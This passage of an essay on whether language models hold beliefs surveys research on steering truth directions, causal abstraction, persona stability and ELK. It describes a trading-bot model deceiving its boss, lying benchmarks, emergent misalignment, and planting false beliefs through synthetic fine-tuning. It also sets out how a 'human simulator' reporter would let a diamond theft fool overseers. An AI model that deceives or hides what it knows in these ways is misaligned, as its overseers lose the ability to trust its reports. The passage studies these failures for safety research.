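Suppose d averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the false-statement average to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, so the push has moved the model three quarters of the way to treating false statements as true. An effect of 0 means the push did not change that average.

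A direction taken from affirmative and negated sentences about cities had an effect on the 13-billion-parameter model of 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. This is good evidence that the model uses something common to sentences about cities and sentences about Spanish.

Accurate classification didn't guarantee a large effect. Marks and Tegmark also used logistic regression to fit a probe to the same city sentences. This probe classified the Spanish statements about as well, but pushing along its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

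### Ruling out mere disruption

A large enough push in any direction may change a model's answers by disrupting its processing, so researchers compare the effect of pushing along the truth direction with the effect of pushing along others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a truth direction using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, an open model, going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. The change was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither was statistically significant.

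The comparison is not always so clear. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether steering could reverse an answer that a model had reached before writing out its reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction always worked better than steering at right angles to it, but steering at right angles still had an effect too large to ignore. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because steering at right angles affected them less.

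A push may also raise the probability of many words, whether or not they are correct. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore subtracts the change in the log probability of random words from the change for correct words. If a push raises the log probability of correct words by 0.5 and that of random words by 0.4, only 0.1 of the effect is specific to correct answers.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an attempt to steer an agent towards a particular action. Steering along the targeted direction succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering along a random one. The paper warns against concluding that the agent doesn't use the representation. The researchers altered only certain layers and directions, and they knew of no direction that worked on this model, so they couldn't check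 that their method could work.

### From the four criteria to belief

Mendozza and Søgaard used steering as part of a test of all four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They trained controlled linear probes on the residual stream, the vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. They also trained probes on single attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and move different information between tokens.

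Large models did well on accuracy, since their activations strongly reflected whether statements were true. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered activations along the probes' directions, which reliably changed the models' later behaviour. They tested coherence with calibrated probes, whose outputs can serve as probabilities, and by applying probes to datasets they were not trained on. Coherence was moderate across models. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

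Mendozza and Søgaard argue that, on some standard accounts of belief such as minimal functionalism, these findings support the view that models can have propositional attitudes. Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, which includes what produces it and what effects it has. A minimal functionalist requires a state to play only the core of that role, not to match everything psychologists have learned about human belief.

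Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the core includes. If a belief only has to vary with the facts and affect behaviour, accuracy and use are enough, but a thermostat's temperature reading also meets that standard. A more plausible core would require a belief to respond to evidence and combine with goals to produce actions. Reliable steering shows that behaviour depends on the state, but behaviour could depend on the state without the state combining with any goal. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) provides some separate evidence on the first requirement. It identified places in models where whether a probe classifies a sentence as true depends on related sentences earlier in the text.

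Moderate coherence is a smaller problem, because people's beliefs are only moderately coherent too. Even if a probe works well on a single head, that head's state may not have the role of a belief. If one head marks a sentence as true and another marks it as false, the model's behaviour depends on how later layers combine their outputs, so the combined state may have that role instead.

### What exactly did the push change?

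An intervention that makes a model answer "false" may have changed the model's belief, but it may instead have made the model more inclined to say "false", or changed a state that tracks a property closely correlated with truth.

Marks and Tegmark's results show that a direction based on how likely text is, rather than whether it is true, can also change a model's answers. They built a dataset of nonfactual text in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. A direction taken from this dataset had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13B model's answers about Spanish, even though probes trained on the dataset were poor at classifying truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish sentences may explain this, but they leave the question open. They also acknowledge that their simple,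 uncontroversial statements can't separate being true from being commonly believed or verifiable.

Where researchers intervene also matters. Marks and Tegmark found activations near the end of the prompt that the model's final step would convert directly into words such as "true". Changing those activations could change the answer without changing any belief. Marks and Tegmark intervened at the end of the statement itself, which makes this explanation less likely, though the activations there might still affect only true-or-false answers.

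We can separate a belief from an inclination to say something by using a task in which the belief shouldn't affect what the model says. A barrister who changes her mind about a client's guilt, for example, will still argue the client's case. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) applies this idea to models' opinions on moral questions. In one set of conversations, the models' replies leaned towards their own opinions when the user disagreed, and steering against those opinions moved the replies towards what the user had asked for. When a user had asked the model to argue against its own side, the model kept to the requested position under the same steering. The steering direction therefore affects the output only in tasks where the model draws on its opinion, and doesn't simply control which side the model argues for.

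An intervention can have a large and specific effect and still mislead us about whether the model holds a belief or attributes it to someone else. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* studies how models handle a story in which Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red. Models appear to store the colour in a general-purpose slot, and a separate mechanism selects whether to report Anna's belief or reality. When the researchers moved the part of the activations that carried the colour from one kind of question into the other, the answer shifted 87–95% of the way to the new colour in three models. The slot serves equally well for reality and for a belief that the model attributes to Anna, so someone who intervened only on questions about reality might wrongly conclude that it held the model's own belief about the cup.

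The haulage firm could design a test that also distinguishes a belief about the bridge from a state about the inspection report. The firm could tell the route planner that the inspector wrote the report without visiting the bridge, so the report is not evidence of the bridge's condition. Engineers would then push state s towards falsity, ask the planner for a lorry route, and separately ask it what the report lists.

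| What the push changed | Does the route avoid the bridge? | Does the answer about the report change? |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that the bridge is safe | Yes | No |
| The state for what the report lists | No | Yes |
| An inclination to call the statement "false" | No | No |

If both answers changed, the engineers might have pushed two states at once, or the planner might have only one state for both answers. They could try a narrower push to find out which. But like the umbrella test, this test can't distinguish a belief about the bridge from a state that represents what all the available evidence supports.

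### Testing a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is more ambitious than the bridge test, which examines only one state. It tests whether an algorithm describes how a network's states work together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. Two circles and two stars do, because the objects match within each pair, but two circles and a moon with a sun don't, because only the circles match.

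A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the objects in the first pair match, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers first give it the two circles with the moon and sun, and it answers "no". They then run it again, but replace the part of its activations that supposedly stores B₂ with the corresponding part from a run in which the second pair matched. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer "yes". The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

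The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The equation requires that we get the same result whether we change the network and translate the outcome, or translate the change and run the algorithm with it.

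A trained network rarely stores B₂ in a separate set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which describes the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Geiger and colleagues report that in one network trained on this task, no group of neurons stored the variables separately, but rotating the coordinates revealed them. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be.

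### Any algorithm, in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if we allow any alignment map. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some map will make the two match if four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

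Roughly, these conditions allow a complicated map to recover the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and find activations that make the network produce the same output. The map then performs the calculation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. On the task with two pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy with a small network whose weights were still random. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models of every size with random weights.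 They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task.

If the haulage firm allowed maps like these, it could match its planner both to an algorithm that tracks the bridge's condition and to one that uses only the report, provided both algorithms produce the planner's actual routes. The theorem doesn't directly undermine a steering experiment like Marks and Tegmark's, which adds the same vector to every false statement, so the method can contribute little of the computation attributed to the model.

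### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without unrestricted maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether A alone is 1 or B alone is 1. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps have different meanings.

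The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 that worked perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every swap test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect mappings across the two.

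As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear what to expect from them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should show why.

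Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network may have two circuits that both compute XOR, just as an aeroplane may have two engines that can each keep it flying, and we can still say what each one does. This redundancy could account for many of the 85 circuits, but it doesn't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. The researchers already had all the network's weights and activations, so more measurements of the same kind wouldn't reduce that number. Ruling out more interpretations requires a stricter standard for accepting them.

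### Why prefer simple maps?

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, or more generally to prefer the simplest explanation. This excludes the contrived maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof. In their largest Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress at the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but admit they can't justify that intuition formally. Simplicity also doesn't single out one explanation of the XOR network, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a very different explanation just because it uses one more node.

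One defence of linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. This reason concerns the network itself and not just our convenience, but it is only a rule of thumb. Researchers have trained small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but one could still be found. They also mention an appeal to natural properties, like Lewis's, but point out that we don't need it to predict and control the network.

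They answer that a good map should keep working on new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂, we can predict that she will also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A map that merely fits past results gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

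Success in predicting new cases justifies a choice of map better than simplicity alone does. We choose which new cases matter according to our purposes, as Geiger and colleagues stress, but whether the map works on them is then a fact about the network. We should prefer a non-linear map if it predicts new cases better than a linear one.

Choosing whichever algorithm fits best can also make a network's mistakes count as accurate representations. Suppose a network makes one mistake and treats a circle and an oval as matching. An algorithm whose variable means *the objects match* will fail to predict this answer. One whose variable means *the objects match, or they are a circle and an oval* will predict it perfectly, but under that algorithm the network hasn't misrepresented anything. This is the disjunction problem again, with the oval in place of the fox. Geiger and colleagues conclude that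 intermediate states seem able to misrepresent only if we prioritize some algorithms over others that may fit better.

Even identifying the right algorithm wouldn't settle what a language model's states are about. B₂ represents whether two faces have the same expression only if the network's inputs represent faces, and Geiger and colleagues assume that they do. If the same network received descriptions of faces, B₂ might represent whether the faces match or whether the descriptions do, and the swaps would give the same results either way. The planner's inputs are text, so we would need to know what that text represents for the planner before an intervention could show that s is about the bridge.

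## Do a model's beliefs stay the same across prompts and roles?

The same text may represent different things for the route planner depending on the rest of the prompt. Suppose the planner treats the bridge as safe when a dispatcher asks for a route, but as unsafe when a trainer asks it to answer as a nervous new driver. The planner may have changed its belief, or it may have only played a role. The two answers also may not belong to a single believer.

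### The network, the conversation or the character

In the paper that introduced quasi-belief, Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* how he rules out the alternatives, but they disagree with his last step.

The trained network is a mathematical function fixed by its design and weights, so it doesn't change during a conversation. But it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. For example, it may argue that the moon landings were real to one user while playing a conspiracy theorist for another. Attributing beliefs to the hardware doesn't solve this problem, because each machine serves many users at once and would be as inconsistent as the network. A single chat would also have several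 believers, since a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas.

A better candidate is the network as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Chalmers calls this a *virtual instance*. But providers sometimes switch models partway through a chat, and he wants the user's interlocutor to remain the same after the switch. He therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

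Beckmann and Butlin object that too little survives a switch. As a model processes text, it stores vectors that attention uses at later tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive the words but not the stored vectors, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

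The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even without a switch, because only the transcript and the weights link one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) describe his view as illusionism, on which the character a user seems to meet is a projection in the user's mind and has no beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored vectors carry far more than the transcript does, but they also report that when a chat moves to another server, the provider usually recomputes almost identical vectors from the transcript. The transcript and weights are therefore enough to determine the vectors, which supports Birch. This matters little for attributing beliefs, since a plan to end on "rabbit" explains the line whether the model stored the plan or worked it out again.

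A whole conversation may be too large a unit, because the model's character can change halfway through. Some users coax a chatbot into presenting itself as a conscious being, a persona that Chalmers calls Aura. In one such conversation with Qwen 3 32B, an open model, Beckmann and Butlin moved the vectors stored for the model's earlier replies towards its usual assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model".

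They therefore add two candidates. One is the stretch of a conversation in which a single persona is active, and the other is the machinery in the network that produces that persona in every conversation. The main difficulty is that a model that has turned into Aura can still draw on everything it stored as the assistant. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and we usually think of him as the same man throughout. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open. The conversation seems the best default for attributing beliefs, because what a user says early in a chat can guide the model's later answers. But those beliefs may still change during the chat.

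### Telling Gemini that it is Qwen

Research on lying, including the MASK benchmark, often assumes that a model keeps the same belief when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues argue that a new prompt may change the belief instead of making the model lie.

In their main example, they used the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, to tell Gemini that it was Qwen. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it went back to calling itself Gemini only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They contrast this with MASK's prompts, which cast the model as a character in a scenario. After those prompts, the simple follow-up "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again.

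Smith and colleagues do not think Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the same follow-up worked when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. Gemini also adopted obviously fictional characters and political figures less firmly. They suggest that a prompt changes a model's belief only if the prompt is plausible. They asked four models whether such prompts would be likely to appear in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than those from MASK.

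On this interpretation, Gemini is like a patient with amnesia who introduces herself by the name on her hospital wristband. If the wristband is wrong, she is mistaken but not lying, and telling her to stop pretending would confuse her.

The control doesn't fully rule out obedience, though. "You can stop roleplaying now" cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't obviously cancel the statement "You are Qwen", so a model that believed it was Gemini and was simply following instructions might behave the same way. A better test would use a task that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, researchers could ask the model to look up its own technical limits and see whose documentation it opens.

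Smith and colleagues also found that they couldn't easily persuade Gemini that it was Qwen when the system prompt was empty, so something in the weights evidently still favours "Gemini". If lasting beliefs are in the weights and active judgments are in the activations, as Chalmers suggests, the model could have a lasting belief that it is Gemini and an active judgment that it is Qwen.

### Role play and lying

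In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro first described itself snapping to attention, with no hint of the adrenaline in its veins, and then replied that they were secure. MASK would count the reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation, since the reply reads like a scene from a novel. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

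An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" doesn't believe it, but he isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make the audience believe it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats chatbot output as make-believe. The comparison with an actor works less well if the reader doesn't know that the model is playing a part. In one well-known test, a model plays a trading bot that can act on inside information and then has to report to its boss. The boss exists only in the test, but if a real firm used the same prompt, the same reply could deceive a real manager. Whether the reply is a lie would then depend partly on whether the model believes the firm is real.

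It also depends on whose beliefs count.

| What the model writes | If the believer is the model in this conversation | If the believer is the character |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent, that the documents are secure | A line of fiction | A lie |
| As Darwin, that the aether transmits light | A line of fiction | Honest but false |
| As Gemini told it is Qwen, that it is Qwen | Honest but false, if the prompt changed its belief | Honest but false |

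Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity when we try to detect falsehood instead of deception. When a model knowingly plays a character, we could count everything it says as false, even if the character is telling the truth, or we could say that fictional statements are neither true nor false.

An actor playing Hamlet still has his own beliefs and acts on them. If he smells smoke, he will leave the stage, even if Hamlet would have stayed. Some models behave similarly. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not.

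Sturgeon and colleagues tested how deeply Llama 3.3 70B adopts such roles. They had the model state a false claim that suited its role, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table also shows how much training raised the probe scores of the false claims, on the same scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

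| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in a historical figure's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer process that trains in the figure's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on bad medical advice made the model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The probe score in that model's row is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, whose scores were among those that rose most. The other two figures in the row cover a wider range of claims.

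The model trained only on a figure's voice often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as if Darwin had reconsidered the aether, and this looks like acting. The longer training produced something closer to belief. After it, the model defended only 13.5% of the false claims its figure would have rejected, so the training hadn't simply taught it to defend any claim.

### Planting a false belief

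Training might also produce a belief that changing the prompt can't remove. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. In their main method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, another model wrote textbooks, news articles and academic papers from an imaginary world in which the fact was true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the weights.

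They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model should use the fact when nobody mentions it. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Robustness.** The belief should survive a warning that the model's training included something false, a request to find errors in a text that states the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model.
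- **Internal representation.** Probes trained on ordinary facts should classify the planted fact as true. In a stricter test, probes trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements should fail to do so.

Direct edits to the weights worked poorly throughout. Models with a persuasive prompt used the planted fact in most tasks but often gave it up under pressure. The documents worked much better, though how well they worked depended on the fact.

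| Kind of planted fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up, and the stricter probes never detected it |
| Earlier events that the training data contradicts | A golfer turned down a rival tour in 2022 | Held up, and escaped the stricter probes in three of five cases |
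| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the stricter probes usually detected it |
| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile, and the stricter probes detected it |

Success in planting beliefs about recent events shows the least, because the model already found many of those claims plausible before training. Success with beliefs about cakes and concrete shows more. Models also kept their planted beliefs when asked to reason for longer. A Qwen model recalled that 350°F was the common advice for baking cakes and still chose 450°F.

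When the stricter probes detect a statement, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. One such probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. The standard probes classified most prompted facts as true, even though the model abandoned many of them when challenged, so a probe reading taken under a single prompt can't show that a belief will last.

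The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" describes this well. Smith and colleagues add that researchers who try to plant a belief in a model still have to check whether the model believes it before using it to test lie detectors.

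### True according to Bob

Models also keep track of what characters believe, as in the story of Anna's cup. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how they do this with short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with tea. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

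1. The model gives each character, object and state an internal marker for its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first state.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the markers for Bob, the bottle and beer together.
3. When someone asks what Bob thinks is in the bottle, it uses the markers for Bob and the bottle to retrieve the marker for the first state.
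4. It uses that marker to find the word "beer", which it gives as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another marker that links the two characters. It uses this marker to look up what Bob did and updates the beliefs it attributes to Carla.

"True according to Bob" is a truth-like property, since it agrees with what is true in the story whenever Bob is right. Unlike the property that swaps Thales for Pythagoras, it has its own mechanism, which helps the model predict what characters will say, so it is a more serious alternative to truth. A probe trained on plain factual sentences might detect what is true according to whoever is speaking, because the implied speaker of those sentences is nearly always right.

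Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, provide some evidence for this possibility. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the right and wrong answers, their measure is

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

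summed over the questions. For example, a question adds 5 to M if its right answer scores 3 and its wrong answer −2, and subtracts 5 if a conversation reverses the scores.

At first, announcing an "opposite day" and giving some reversed answers made M negative. The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting which answer fit the context, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. They then gave Gemma a prewritten conversation in which it praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. M became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%. In a dialogue where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as Gemma played each side.

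M hardly changed after Gemma told a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, so Gemma seems to treat "true in this story" differently from "true according to the character I am playing". The stable scores for general science don't show that the probe tracks truth regardless of the speaker, because someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

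Sturgeon and colleagues found better evidence that models can represent truth separately from a character's opinion. In their study, the direction separating false claims a historical figure would have accepted from those he would have rejected was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. It is unclear why the two studies differ. They used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues scored Gemma's own "yes" or "no", whereas Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message. Whether the scored text is in the user's message or the model's reply can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the reply.

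### No settled belief, or one for each context

One could conclude from these findings that models have no settled beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe the changes in Gemma as role play rather than changes of belief. If a model's answer about whether it is conscious reverses with every turn of a dialogue, calling either answer its belief explains very little.

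Another response, which Chalmers allows for, is that models have beliefs relative to a context. Gemini would then believe that it is Qwen in one conversation and Gemini in the next. But this becomes trivial if every prompt counts as a separate context, because any answer would then express a belief relative to its own prompt. To avoid this, we have to specify the context without looking at the answer, and the belief has to guide several tasks within that context. The belief also has to last more than a moment. This isn't guaranteed even within one conversation, since Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs can shift while a model reasons.

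We say that an actor playing a prince believes he is an actor and is pretending, because this explains both why he speaks his lines and why he stops when the curtain falls. We don't say that he believes he is a prince relative to the play. But the patient with the wrong wristband isn't pretending, so we say that she has a false belief. We can likewise ask whether one settled belief, together with a reason to pretend, explains what a model does both in and out of a role.

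Llama, after light training to speak as Darwin, can be described as keeping its own beliefs while playing a role, since it usually withdraws the outdated claims when challenged. When Gemini is told that it is Qwen, it is somewhat better described as having a belief that depends on the conversation. Neither description fits the model with two attitudes to the inverse cube law. The chakra case is unresolved because Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma would defend its claims or act on them.

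More capable models don't necessarily have steadier beliefs. Within the Gemma 3 family, Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the 4-billion-parameter model and the largest changes in the 27-billion-parameter one. The haulage firm needs its planner's belief about the bridge to stay the same across the requests that dispatchers actually send, rather than every possible prompt, and to return when a trainer's role play is over.

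## Can a model be trained to report what it believes?

Even if the route planner has a steady belief about the bridge, the haulage firm still has to find out what that belief is. Asking the planner would be easier than searching its activations, but a model gives whatever answers its training favours. The firm would therefore have to train the planner to report what it believes, even about bridges that nobody at the firm can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem, now known as ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group.

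### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and anti-theft devices. One model, the *predictor*, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. A search program tests many sequences on the predictor, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good. The video may look good because the actions stop a thief, or because they put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. People watching the video couldn't tell which. But if there is a picture, the predictor must have taken it into account to predict the video correctly, so it seems to know the picture is there.

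Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers reward it for matching their own answers in cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would earn full marks:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words.
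- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

Suppose the person sorts the diamond's possible locations into three categories: in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor instead represents what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its coordinates into one of the person's categories. The human simulator does not use those points and reasons from the video as the person would.

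The two reporters agree whenever a person would judge the video correctly, so the trainers' answers fit both equally well unless the trainers make mistakes. Mistakes favour the human simulator, because it copies them.

The reporters may disagree about few of the possible plans but many of the plans that the system carries out. Suppose the search considers 1,000 plans, of which 950 visibly fail, 40 protect the diamond and 10 only appear to. The reporters disagree only about the last 10, which are 1% of the plans. But the human simulator approves both the 40 and the 10, so a system that picks one of those 50 at random has a 20% chance of losing the diamond.

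### Better data and penalties

The trainers could look for data on which the human simulator fails. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the correct answers. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might exploit one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the case wrong, but one that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks all hundred, would get it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

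Christiano and colleagues conclude that training has to take account of how a reporter reaches its answers. They consider several penalties, including one on complexity, which could favor the direct translator because it needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, the mapping may grow with the predictor even if the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

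Another penalty would discourage a reporter from relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished video. But a robber might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The human simulator could therefore answer earlier than the direct translator.

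These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, not that they usually would. But the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works in the worst case, and in early 2022 it offered prizes for proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

### Why truth under some interpretation is cheap

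Even a guarantee that the reporter translates the predictor's states might not be enough. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* (2022), a LessWrong post by c.trout on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), treats the trainers' answers as sentences and the parts of the predictor's network as the things those sentences could be about. Training then amounts to searching for a dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the network so that the trainers' answers are true.

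But many dictionaries can do this. Suppose one unit in the network is on when the diamond is in the vault, and another is on when a picture covers the camera.

| What happens | Diamond unit | Picture unit | Trainer's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | On | Off | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Off | Off | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Off | On | Yes |

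If "the diamond is in the vault" means that the diamond unit is on, the trainer's last answer is false. If it means that at least one of the two units is on, all three answers are true, so training will favor that dictionary. This is the disjunction problem again, because the trainer's mistake becomes part of the sentence's meaning. Without the last case, both dictionaries would fit all the trainer's answers.

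In an extreme case, a reporter could predict the trainer's answer and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes the answer true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. His result doesn't guarantee that a given network has enough parts for such an interpretation, but a reporter that could use a new interpretation for every answer would need only a few parts. It would give the same answers as the human simulator, and each answer would be true of the network under the interpretation chosen for it.

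A report can therefore easily be true under some interpretation. We want it to be true under the *intended* interpretation, which links "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond. Scrambling the names of cities left every truth value unchanged, but these rival dictionaries lead to different answers in new cases, and the owner could lose the diamond by relying on the wrong one.

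The post's title refers to its further claim that we shouldn't train the reporter to say what is true. If the predictor wrongly expects the diamond to be safe, a reporter of its beliefs should answer "safe". A reporter that corrected the mistake would reveal nothing about the predictor, and building one would amount to automating science. The post is right about the goal, but it understates the value of truth as evidence of what the predictor believes. If the predictor forecasts well, an interpretation on which it is mostly right about diamonds and cameras explains its success, which is a reason to prefer that interpretation.

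### Learning from experts and from the network's history

One remedy in the post is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who study how networks compute. The trainers would ask the reporter about one part of the network and compare its answer with that of an expert who had examined the same part with every available tool. They would begin with small parts and work up to the predictor's conclusions about the diamond. The reporter's answers would then have to depend on the network's structure.

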